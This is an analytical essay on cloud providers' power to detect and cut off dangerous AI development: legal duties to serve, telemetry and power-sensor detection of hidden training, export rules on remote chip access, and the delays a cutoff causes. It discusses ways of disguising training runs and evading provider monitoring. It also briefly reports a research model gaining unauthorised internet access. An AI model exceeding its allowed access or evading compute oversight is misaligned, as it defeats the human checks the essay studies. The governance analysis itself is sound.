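The appeals court found that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws, but the one that favors the department keeps Anthropic out of the department's contracts.

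Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It complained that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

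Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's policies, defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a company keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military relies on. An army that plans around a tool needs to know that it will work. But the department could have met that need by buying from someone else, which the California court said it was free to do, without also barring its contractors from using Claude in their defense work.

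The appeals court's reasoning could apply more strongly to cloud providers than to Anthropic, which could not switch Claude off. Microsoft or AWS can disable a subscription remotely, as Microsoft did to the Israeli unit. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. An acceptable-use policy is such a restriction, so a provider might have to promise the Pentagon what Google and Amazon reportedly promised Israel under Project Nimbus.

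### A duty with exceptions

A duty to serve every lawful customer would forbid cutoffs that many people approve of as well as those they resent. Dangerous uses of computing are often still legal. Few laws prohibit training an AI model that might help someone design a weapon, so a provider under a strict duty would have to rent chips to the developer. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that equal-access rules could cover AI models as well as clouds. Without a suitable exception, such a rule would have given the Pentagon the unrestricted use of Claude that Anthropic refused.

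The alternative is a duty to serve, with a list of permitted reasons for refusal and an independent reviewer to check them. If the list covered nonpayment, illegal use, sanctions, lack of capacity, attacks on other people's systems, and serious danger to life, the cases already described might be decided as follows.

| Customer | Duty to serve all lawful uses | Duty with listed exceptions |
|---|---|---|
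| Solana validators | Hetzner must serve them | Hetzner must serve them unless it lacks capacity |
| Parler | AWS must serve it unless the posts are illegal | AWS may suspend it if the threats are serious enough |
| NSO Group | Depends on whether the spying is illegal, and where | AWS may act at once against attacks on phones |
| Israeli unit | Microsoft must serve it if the surveillance is lawful | Depends on the evidence linking the recordings to airstrikes |
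| Developer of a dangerous but legal AI model | The provider must serve it | The provider may refuse if it can show a serious danger |

The exceptions seem better than the strict rule in every row, but the result in the last row depends on how much proof the law demands. Suppose 100 applicants want to train a model with a dangerous skill, and each has a 10 percent chance of misusing it. Today a provider can refuse all of them, which on average stops ten dangerous customers and wrongs 90 honest ones. If the law let it refuse only when misuse was more likely than not, it would have to accept all 100. The law should therefore require less proof when the possible harm is greater. Reasonable suspicion might be enough to refuse a customer whose weapon could kill thousands, but a provider should need much stronger evidence to refuse to host a forum it finds offensive.

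The law could also treat applicants and existing customers differently. An applicant refused by one provider can usually try another, while a customer with years of data in one cloud may lose its business if cut off. Providers could stay free to decline applicants but need a listed reason to cut off existing customers. This rule would have given Parler a case against AWS, but not against the six hosts that turned it away afterward. Providers would also question applicants more closely, making it harder for some honest customers to get an account.

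Whoever reviews these decisions would hold considerable power. The California court found that the US government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and a regulator with similar motives could pressure providers to keep its allies online or drop its critics. Judges or independent arbitrators would be safer than officials who answer to a minister, but they are slower, and a wrongly suspended business could fail while waiting for a ruling.

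A provider that acted in an emergency and then lost the review could have to compensate the customer for lost sales, a liability that standard contracts now exclude. That risk would make providers check their facts before cutting someone off, but it would also make them hesitate when a customer really was dangerous. Excusing reasonable mistakes would reduce that hesitation, but it would restore most of the protection AWS has under its current contract.

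## Would a provider detect and stop dangerous AI work?

Letting providers refuse dangerous AI developers would help only if providers could recognize them. To stop a dangerous project, a provider has to know who the customer is, see what the rented machines are doing, judge that the work is dangerous, and act before the harm is done. If each step independently had an 80 percent chance of success, the provider would stop only about 41 percent of dangerous projects.

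Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers should help detect and stop dangerous AI work. They propose four roles for providers: protecting developers' models from theft, keeping records of who uses how much compute, checking what customers say about their work, and denying compute to those who break the rules. Banks do something similar when they verify customers' identities and act against illegal flows of money. The proposal covers only the developers of the most capable models, so most cloud customers would not notice it.

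### Knowing the customer

Providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details and the internet addresses they connect from. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information. But few customers ask for tens of thousands of AI chips, so a provider can investigate each one, as banks do with high-risk clients. The investigation may include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners.

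The US government has tried to make such checks compulsory. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* relied on an executive order from the end of President Trump's first term and on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The proposal counted anyone with a 25 percent stake in a customer as an owner, a stricter test than the 50 percent rule in sanctions law.

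Providers would also have had to report foreign customers whose work could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty would have applied when a provider knew of such work or was aware of a high probability of it. Willful blindness would have counted as awareness. The Commerce Department could then have blocked or restricted customers it suspected of malicious cyber activity, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

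The government rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The Commerce rule was still a proposal that March, and the department doesn't seem to have adopted it since. Even if adopted, the rule would have exempted American customers.

A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centers, and the Commerce Department's earlier guidance treated the sale of computing capacity as outside export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule requires a license to supply chips to a data center that gives a company based in China or certain other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a measure of chip speed), or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

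Chip suppliers must now ask foreign data centers who their customers are and who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data center's failure to answer counts as a red flag. Data centers already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

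The rule gives some hosts a strong reason to learn who their largest customers are, but it is based on customers' nationality, not the danger of their work. A host needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company for a harmless translation model, but doesn't need one under this rule to rent the same chips to a Dutch company whose model could help design a weapon.

### Seeing what the machines are doing

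Heim and colleagues interviewed commercial providers and read their privacy policies to find out what a host can observe.

| Information | Does the host have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Often |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the work would probably run more slowly |
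| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some hosts do | Yes, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| Code, data and model settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the most reliable evidence. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use gives the most computing a customer could have done, and therefore the largest model it could have trained. Biden's order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run of that size needed about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. A customer with 1,000 H100s for a month has less than 1 percent of that capacity, so a provider can quickly rule out nearly every customer.

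A developer could split a large run among several accounts or providers. Heim and colleagues want providers to track how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, because a very high rate for a short time might be part of a larger run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises anyone checking a cloud provider to assume that all its customers might be working together.

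A customer with 60,000 chips might also be using them for inference, the computation that runs a finished model. Training is distinguishable from inference because it involves extra steps. Both use the model to make predictions, but training then calculates backward how each of the model's internal numbers (its weights) should change, and updates them. The backward calculation takes about twice as much computing as the predictions, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text.

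Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary readings from Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use, can distinguish training from other work. Their software checked the readings once a second and was 98.2 percent accurate, without seeing any code or data. It mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. If a provider used it to check 1,000 large customers, 10 of whom were secretly training models, it would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 30 others, so three out of four flagged customers would be innocent.

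Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool the software with 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with decoy inference. It caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training that ran on several chips. It did worst, at 43 percent, against an evader who had studied an earlier version of the software and was training a small add-on to an existing model on one chip. Their largest tests used eight chips, so the results may not hold for 60,000 chips, but large runs should be harder to hide because the chips have to exchange so much data.

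A customer who controlled all the software on a rented machine might be able to forge these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip. From five seconds of recording, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which cut its speed by 28 to 69 percent. If costs rise in proportion to time, a $100 million run disguised in these ways would cost between $139 million and $326 million.

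Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and they acknowledge that their method needs physical access to the hardware. Physical access is easier for a cloud provider than for a government inspector, because the provider owns the data center. Detection matters mainly for customers who lie about their work, since most large AI developers announce their new models and so have no reason to disguise their training.

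### Judging the danger

A provider that knows a customer is training a very large model still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. Microsoft's lawyers had a similar problem with the Israeli military unit, because they could examine business records but not the stored files. Seeing the code and data would help only partly, since developers often have to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

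Heim and colleagues use the amount of compute used to train a model as a stand-in for its danger, because new abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so regulators would have to keep revising any fixed limit. Training compute is also a poor guide to the danger of a small model built for a narrow purpose, such as designing viruses. Biden's order required developers to report whether they had trained their largest models on biological sequence data, but the provider could not have checked, because it doesn't see the data.

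Some recent chips could let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest of it. These chips can run a program in a sealed area that the host can't see into, and certify what ran there. A developer might use this to show that it ran a particular safety test and passed. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered the technique promising but not yet proven in commercial use.

Harmful uses of finished models are even harder to recognize. Suppose two customers each rent 500 chips to run the same free model. One answers students' homework questions, and the other writes fraudulent emails. Their power use, memory use and bills could be almost identical. The provider would probably hear about the fraud from victims, much as AWS learned about NSO's spyware servers from Amnesty. A cyberattack might be easier to notice, because its traffic has to leave the provider's network. A company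 that sells access to its own model, as Anthropic does, can be better placed to notice misuse, because customers' requests usually pass through its software.

Inference can also use a lot of compute, so a job's size is a weaker sign that it is training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, sometimes using as much compute as a small training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules. A provider that watched only for huge training runs could miss a customer that rented an ordinary number of chips and ran an existing model on them for months.

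A government could make the judgment instead of the provider. Heim and colleagues suggest that the law could forbid providers from supplying more than a certain amount of compute until the developer shows proof of official approval. The provider would then only have to check a document, which is much closer to what banks and airlines already do. In the United States this would probably require a new law. The president's emergency powers reach foreign customers, but Heim and colleagues found no clear way to use providers to oversee American customers.

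### Acting in time

Cutting off an account is technically easy, and providers do it every day. Stopping one dangerous model is harder, because the provider can't normally tell which of a customer's programs is running it. If a developer ran a dangerous model and a hospital's chatbot from the same account, the provider might therefore shut down both.

A provider has weeks to react to a large training run. Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). If they were all as fast as H100s, a 10²⁶-operation run would take the whole data center about 25 days. The provider would also have some warning, since the customer has to reserve the chips beforehand. But a finished model could do serious harm within hours, and Microsoft took 50 days to act on the reports about the Israeli unit.

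California came close to requiring hosts to prepare for such an emergency. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the operator of a computing cluster would have had duties toward any customer using enough compute to train such a model:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
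- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep records of these checks for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

A July draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a cluster as linked machines capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, so small hosts would have been exempt.

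The bill required operators to be able to shut customers down, but its section on clusters did not specify when they had to do so, so an operator could have complied without ever shutting anyone down. The penalties were also small for companies of this size, at up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, saying it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). His objection would apply to any scheme that relies mainly on counting chips.

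### What a provider stands to lose

Sanctions tend to make providers too quick to refuse small customers, but providers have an incentive to keep serving large AI developers. No general American law seems to punish a provider for hosting the training of a dangerous model, and the customer may be worth billions of dollars.

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month. If that price is right and Anthropic paid it throughout the third quarter, SpaceX received $3.75 billion. Its cloud revenue for the quarter was roughly $5 billion, according to Synergy's figures, so Anthropic may have supplied about three-quarters of it. A SpaceX manager who wanted to cut Anthropic off because of doubts about one of its models would have to propose giving up that revenue.

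The harm a mistaken shutdown could cause also discourages providers from acting. If 60,000 chips rent for an assumed $2 an hour each, wrongly stopping a training run for a week would waste about $20 million of computing time. The developer could usually restart from its last saved copy, so most of the loss would be delay. Wrongly shutting down a finished model could be much worse, because everyone who depended on it would also lose service. Heim and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as reducing a customer's compute while the provider investigates.

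A provider's standard terms would protect it from most claims for lost sales, but a customer this large can negotiate its own contract. Victims of a dangerous model might sue the provider for failing to act, though they would probably have to show that it knew or should have known about the danger. That gives a provider a reason not to examine customers' work too closely. The proposed Commerce rule would have weakened that reason where the customer was foreign, by treating willful blindness as a form of knowledge.

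After SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that SpaceX had the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". The press release did not mention this condition, and Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. Software developer Simon Willison assumes in a blog post that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls the condition a new supply chain risk for Anthropic (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

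Musk also has commercial reasons to want the chips back, since SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that he later described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice, and that he said SpaceX might need the capacity if compute became "super tight". SpaceX could cancel this way without showing any harm, but 90 days is too slow for an emergency, since Colossus 1 could finish three 10²⁶-operation runs in that time.

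Musk's post seems to be the only public claim by a compute supplier that it can take capacity back from an AI developer whose AI does harm. No supplier is publicly known to have done so, but private contracts may contain similar clauses, and a provider could have quietly turned a developer away.

Some of the largest developers have no independent host to stop them. Google trains its models on its own machines, and other labs have close financial ties to the companies that rent them chips. Heim and colleagues warn that these labs and their hosts have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They propose closer outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, eventually, rules to keep hosts independent enough of the developers they serve.

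## Could a cutoff stop a determined AI developer?

If a cloud provider detects a dangerous AI project and shuts down the customer's machines, the effect depends mostly on what other chips the customer can use. No outside provider can cut off a developer that owns its data centers. A developer with several suppliers loses part of its capacity, and one with government backing may get other machines, perhaps slower ones. A small group that rents by the hour can open an account with another provider the same day.

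### Where the leading developers get their chips

Epoch AI, an American research group, compares fleets of different AI chips by converting them into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total speed. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. The information on suppliers below comes from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *AI Chip Owners*.

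| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; Google and Amazon added since 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Mainly Amazon and Google; CoreWeave and SpaceX added in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Its parent, Meta, which also rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
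| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Its parent, SpaceX |

The estimates are rough. DeepMind's real figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

No cloud provider could stop Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI, and Meta would lose only what it rents on top of its own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they look much more exposed. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Of the five, only Meta has no cloud business, so a few refusals could close off most of the market to a developer without its own machines.

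A single refusal would do much less. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's total computing power. If Amazon had cut off access to the campus then, Anthropic would still have had the equivalent of nearly 700,000. Anthropic has since signed a deal with CoreWeave and rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1. It probably did so to get more chips, but the extra suppliers also protect it from a cutoff.

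A developer that loses some of its chips can also choose which work to cut back. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the rest for serving users, so it could protect a training run by slowing its service to users. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has already made a similar choice. It has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read since mid-November 2026, and people familiar with the matter said it was moving chips to training, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

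### Losing the chips halfway through training

If a developer rents 100,000 chips from one provider and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's order, takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The provider cuts the developer off halfway, after about 14.5 days. The developer has 10,000 chips elsewhere, which are a tenth as fast in total, so the second half takes about 145 days. The model is finished 130 days late. In general:

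*delay = days of training left × (chips before ÷ chips after − 1)*

| Chips left after the cutoff | Days to finish the second half | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 18 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 29 | 14 |
| 20,000 | 72 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 145 | 130 |

The delay grows much faster than the number of chips lost. If the developer had rented 20,000 chips from each of five providers, a refusal by one provider would delay it by about four days, and refusals by four would delay it by 58 days.

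These figures assume that the developer can reach a recent saved copy of the half-trained model. If the only copy is in the suspended account, the developer has to start again, which would take 289 days on 10,000 chips. They also assume that the remaining chips work together as efficiently as the original ones, which is optimistic if they are of different makes or in different buildings. Heim and colleagues' estimate of the chips needed for a run of this size implies about half the speed per chip assumed here, which would double every number in the table.

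A bigger weakness of the calculation is its assumption that the developer would just wait for 145 days. If it found another 100,000 chips after a month, the run would finish a little less than 30 days late, because the 10,000 chips would have kept working. A rich developer's delay is therefore roughly the time it needs to find new chips, and the 130 days are closer to a maximum.

How long a developer would take to find replacement chips depends on the market. Epoch AI estimates that chips equal to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers probably used less than half of them. A developer looking for 100,000 H100s would need only 0.6 percent of the total. But most of those chips already had users, and by May 2026 the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent in the year, so the developer would probably have to outbid another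 customer or wait for a new data center to open.

The delay also depends heavily on when the cutoff happens. With 10,000 chips in reserve, a developer cut off a tenth of the way through the run finishes 234 days late, compared with 26 days for one cut off nine-tenths of the way through.

### Running a finished model

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Moonshot reportedly recommends that customers hosting the model connect at least 64 server chips (Asianet Newsable, *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*). That is one chip for every 1,560 in the training example.

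Memory explains most of the number. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 2.8 terabytes, so just storing it takes 35 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. The chips also need memory for the text they are processing.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, 64 chips cost about $3,100 a day, and the training run in the example would cost about $139 million. A small group could not pay for that training with or without a cutoff, but it could afford to run somebody else's finished model for months. If its provider dropped it, the group would need 64 chips from any other provider and a copy of the model, which takes about 37 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

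The only thing a provider might deprive the group of is its copy of the model. A group that had adapted a model for a harmful purpose and kept it only in a suspended AWS account would lose that work. A careful group would keep another copy, so this would mostly work against careless ones.

Selling a model to the public takes more computing with each extra user. Demand for Kimi K3 was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within 48 hours of its release. A cutoff could take a popular chatbot away from millions of people and still leave its developer with enough chips to run the model privately.

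### How Chinese developers came to rent abroad

Chinese developers offer the best real-world test of a large cutoff. They are skilled and determined, some have rich parent companies, and their government wants them to succeed.

Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent the advanced American chips they could not import. They did so mostly in Southeast Asia, and some reserved capacity for five to seven years, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in May. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Chinese-made chips tend to end up in smaller clusters, so rented chips made up a larger share of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, about a third, or the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s.

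ChinaTalk describes its figures as illustrative. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that nearly a quarter of China's compute is rented and another fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Its estimate of rented compute is close enough to ChinaTalk's to show that Chinese developers stood to lose a lot.

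Chinese companies also depended on a few places for overseas compute. About 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Most of the rest is in an Oracle data center in Indonesia. In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, though no rule yet required it to.

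### The rule of November 19

The Commerce Department's new rule turned such refusals into something close to a legal duty, by requiring licenses where Chinese companies rent more than a small cluster abroad. The rule is hard to avoid by rearranging contracts:

- Linked data centers that pool their computing count as one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
- A license can be necessary even when the data center's customer is not Chinese, if that customer is training models for a Chinese company.
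- Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if the data center starts using them for restricted customers, as National Law Review explains.

A single provider normally can't stop a developer it drops from moving to another host, but the rule can, because it now applies to every foreign host with these chips.

The rule still leaves ways for Chinese companies to keep renting. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which pick the videos or products a user sees. DayOne, the company behind the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, so a generous reading of the exemption could spare a lot of capacity. The rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the department to clarify this. The department will decide license applications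 case by case and hasn't said what it will weigh.

The department's legal authority is also uncertain. It had earlier issued guidance that such services fell outside export controls. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which, as WilmerHale points out, suggests it thought it needed the bill. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not voted on it. A data center company that challenged the rule in court could use this history as evidence.

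Hosts already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). That deadline, like SpaceX's 90-day notice period for Anthropic, is far too slow to stop a dangerous model in an emergency, but the rule was meant to reduce China's supply of computing over years.

### What the lost chips cost Moonshot

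Among leading Chinese developers, Moonshot is probably the most exposed to the rule, because it rents its computing and prefers overseas providers. No single supplier could give it enough of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to train Kimi K3, so it reportedly combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia systems in Thailand.

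Moonshot then looked for chips in Europe. People familiar with the talks said it sought groups of 8,000 or more, mainly to run its models, and that one proposal would have required it to pay 30 to 50 percent more up front than a non-Chinese customer, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). The hosts and their lenders wanted protection in case a government later banned the arrangement, so the prospect of a cutoff worsened the terms proposed to Moonshot before the rule existed. None of the sources said that a deal had closed.

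Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, said Moonshot expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. The same person said computing available in China could not make up the shortfall, and estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center.

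This is the most specific estimate of what a cutoff would do to a leading developer, but it comes from one anonymous person and describes a complete loss of overseas computing, which has not happened. Moonshot is also slowing down because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In VOA's report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation mainly slows the refinement of existing models, while losing rented chips mainly slows the very large training runs behind new ones. If K4 arrives in mid-2027, outsiders will struggle to say how much each contributed to the delay.

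### How other Chinese developers are coping

Large companies have more alternatives if they are cut off. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold big stockpiles of Nvidia chips and are first in line for Chinese ones. Even so, Tencent's president has admitted that its model training will slow, and Alibaba's chief executive expects the company to do more training on chips from its own subsidiary.

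Better methods can make up for some of the lost computing by reducing how much a developer needs. On November 23 the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Z.AI made this claim while promoting its product, and its larger model, GLM-5.5, has missed its planned November release. But a developer that needs only a quarter of the computing for the same result can lose three-quarters of its chips and still keep to its old schedule.

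DeepSeek has moved furthest from American hardware. Tom's Hardware's *AI disruptor DeepSeek's next-gen model delayed by Nvidia GPU export restrictions* recounts a June 2025 report by The Information that a shortage of Nvidia chips had stalled the company's next model. By November 2026 DeepSeek was training a new flagship, V5, on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to people familiar with the matter. If V5 succeeds, it will show that a developer can train a leading model without chips that the United States controls.

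Huawei planned to make only about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want, and American controls on chip-making equipment limit how quickly it can increase production. One of China's largest data centers, a site in Inner Mongolia that Huawei has filled with its own chips, has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

SpaceX has been aiming to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. If it has reached that target, the Huawei site, at seven percent of that size, is equal to about 98,000 H100s. That is nearly the same as the 100,000 chips in the example, so the site could in principle finish a 10²⁶-operation run in about a month. It is less certain that Huawei's systems can run reliably for that long, and Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out. A government willing to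 give one project its best data center can probably complete a run of this size whatever foreign providers do. But the computing used to train leading models has been growing four or five times a year, so the same country may not be able to complete later, larger runs.

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect on the whole country as months of delay in reaching a given amount of advanced computing. It estimates that for every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops, China will be a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, and it expects the gap in model capabilities to be narrower than the gap in computing.

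A delay can put a small company out of business. Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek are not profitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar warns that without another business to fall back on, "stalling out is an existential risk." A cutoff could therefore end a company that was technically able to continue. Its engineers would probably take their knowledge to a competitor.

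### Work that cutoffs don't reach

Large cloud providers could not stop some AI work even if they all cooperated. The clearest example is running a model whose developer has published its weights, as many Chinese developers do. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on rented machines or their own. Stopping one copy doesn't affect the others, and nobody, including the developer, can take back the published weights.

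Providers have a harder time cutting off a developer who steals computing, because they have no contract with the thief to cancel. They can suspend the account the thief is using, but that also cuts off the customer who owns it. Theft suits small jobs better than large ones, since a $139 million training run would be too large to hide on other people's bills.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Moonshot's engineers reportedly improved the connections between separate data centers to train Kimi K3 across them. Spreading the work usually slows training somewhat, but a developer cut off by one provider loses only part of its computing capacity.

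Providers abroad may have no reason to cooperate with a cutoff. American law reaches a data center in Malaysia mainly because its operator wants more American chips, so the law has much less influence over one in China that runs on Huawei chips. Customers that American companies have cut off have also tended to find alternatives. Russian companies bought banned software through intermediaries, and the Israeli military unit that Microsoft cut off allegedly moved its recordings to another provider.

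### Government orders and a developer's own halt

A government can also act on the developer directly. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, Anthropic had to comply, but its suppliers, including Amazon and Google, did not have to do anything, and Anthropic kept its chips. An order like this can reach a finished model, which cloud cutoffs are bad at stopping. It works only while the developer has the only copy and must obey the government, so it would not have worked on Kimi K3.

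The developer itself can act fastest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

| | A provider's cutoff | The June 2026 order | OpenAI's halt system |
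|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Every provider the developer could use | The government and the developer | The developer |
| What stops | Everything in the account | Customers' use of two models | The output of one job |
| What the developer keeps | Saved copies and chips elsewhere | The models and all its chips | Everything |
| Main weakness | The developer can move | Developers outside US jurisdiction can ignore it | The developer has to want to stop |

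The weaknesses in the last row differ enough that the methods can compensate for one another. A halt system is the best tool when a model misbehaves and its developer is alarmed. It can't stop a developer determined to continue, and an order might not stop one willing to break the law. A provider can shut down the machines without the developer's agreement, so a cutoff is most useful for enforcing an order the developer has ignored.

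### When to rely on a cutoff

The best argument for relying on cutoffs is that a delay can be very useful. A government with 130 extra days before a dangerous model existed could get a court order, test an early version or negotiate with the developer. The training runs that need the most computing are also the hardest to move. A run ten times larger than the example would take 289 days on the same 100,000 chips, and losing nine-tenths of the chips halfway through would delay it by more than three years unless the developer found replacements.

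The argument against a cutoff is that delay may be its only benefit, and that it has drawbacks. Developers who lose access to chips have more reason to steal other companies' models, and ChinaTalk warns that American laboratories will need better security because of the November rule. The rule has also left data centers in Asia with spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Other developers can now rent that capacity, and the rule doesn't prevent a dangerous developer based outside the restricted countries from doing so.

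A cutoff works only if the developer has few suppliers or its suppliers act together, because a refusal by one supplier in five delays the developer by only days. Joint action probably needs government backing, as it had in November, because of antitrust law. The cutoff must also come quickly and early in the run, and the work must need so many chips that the developer can't replace them within weeks.

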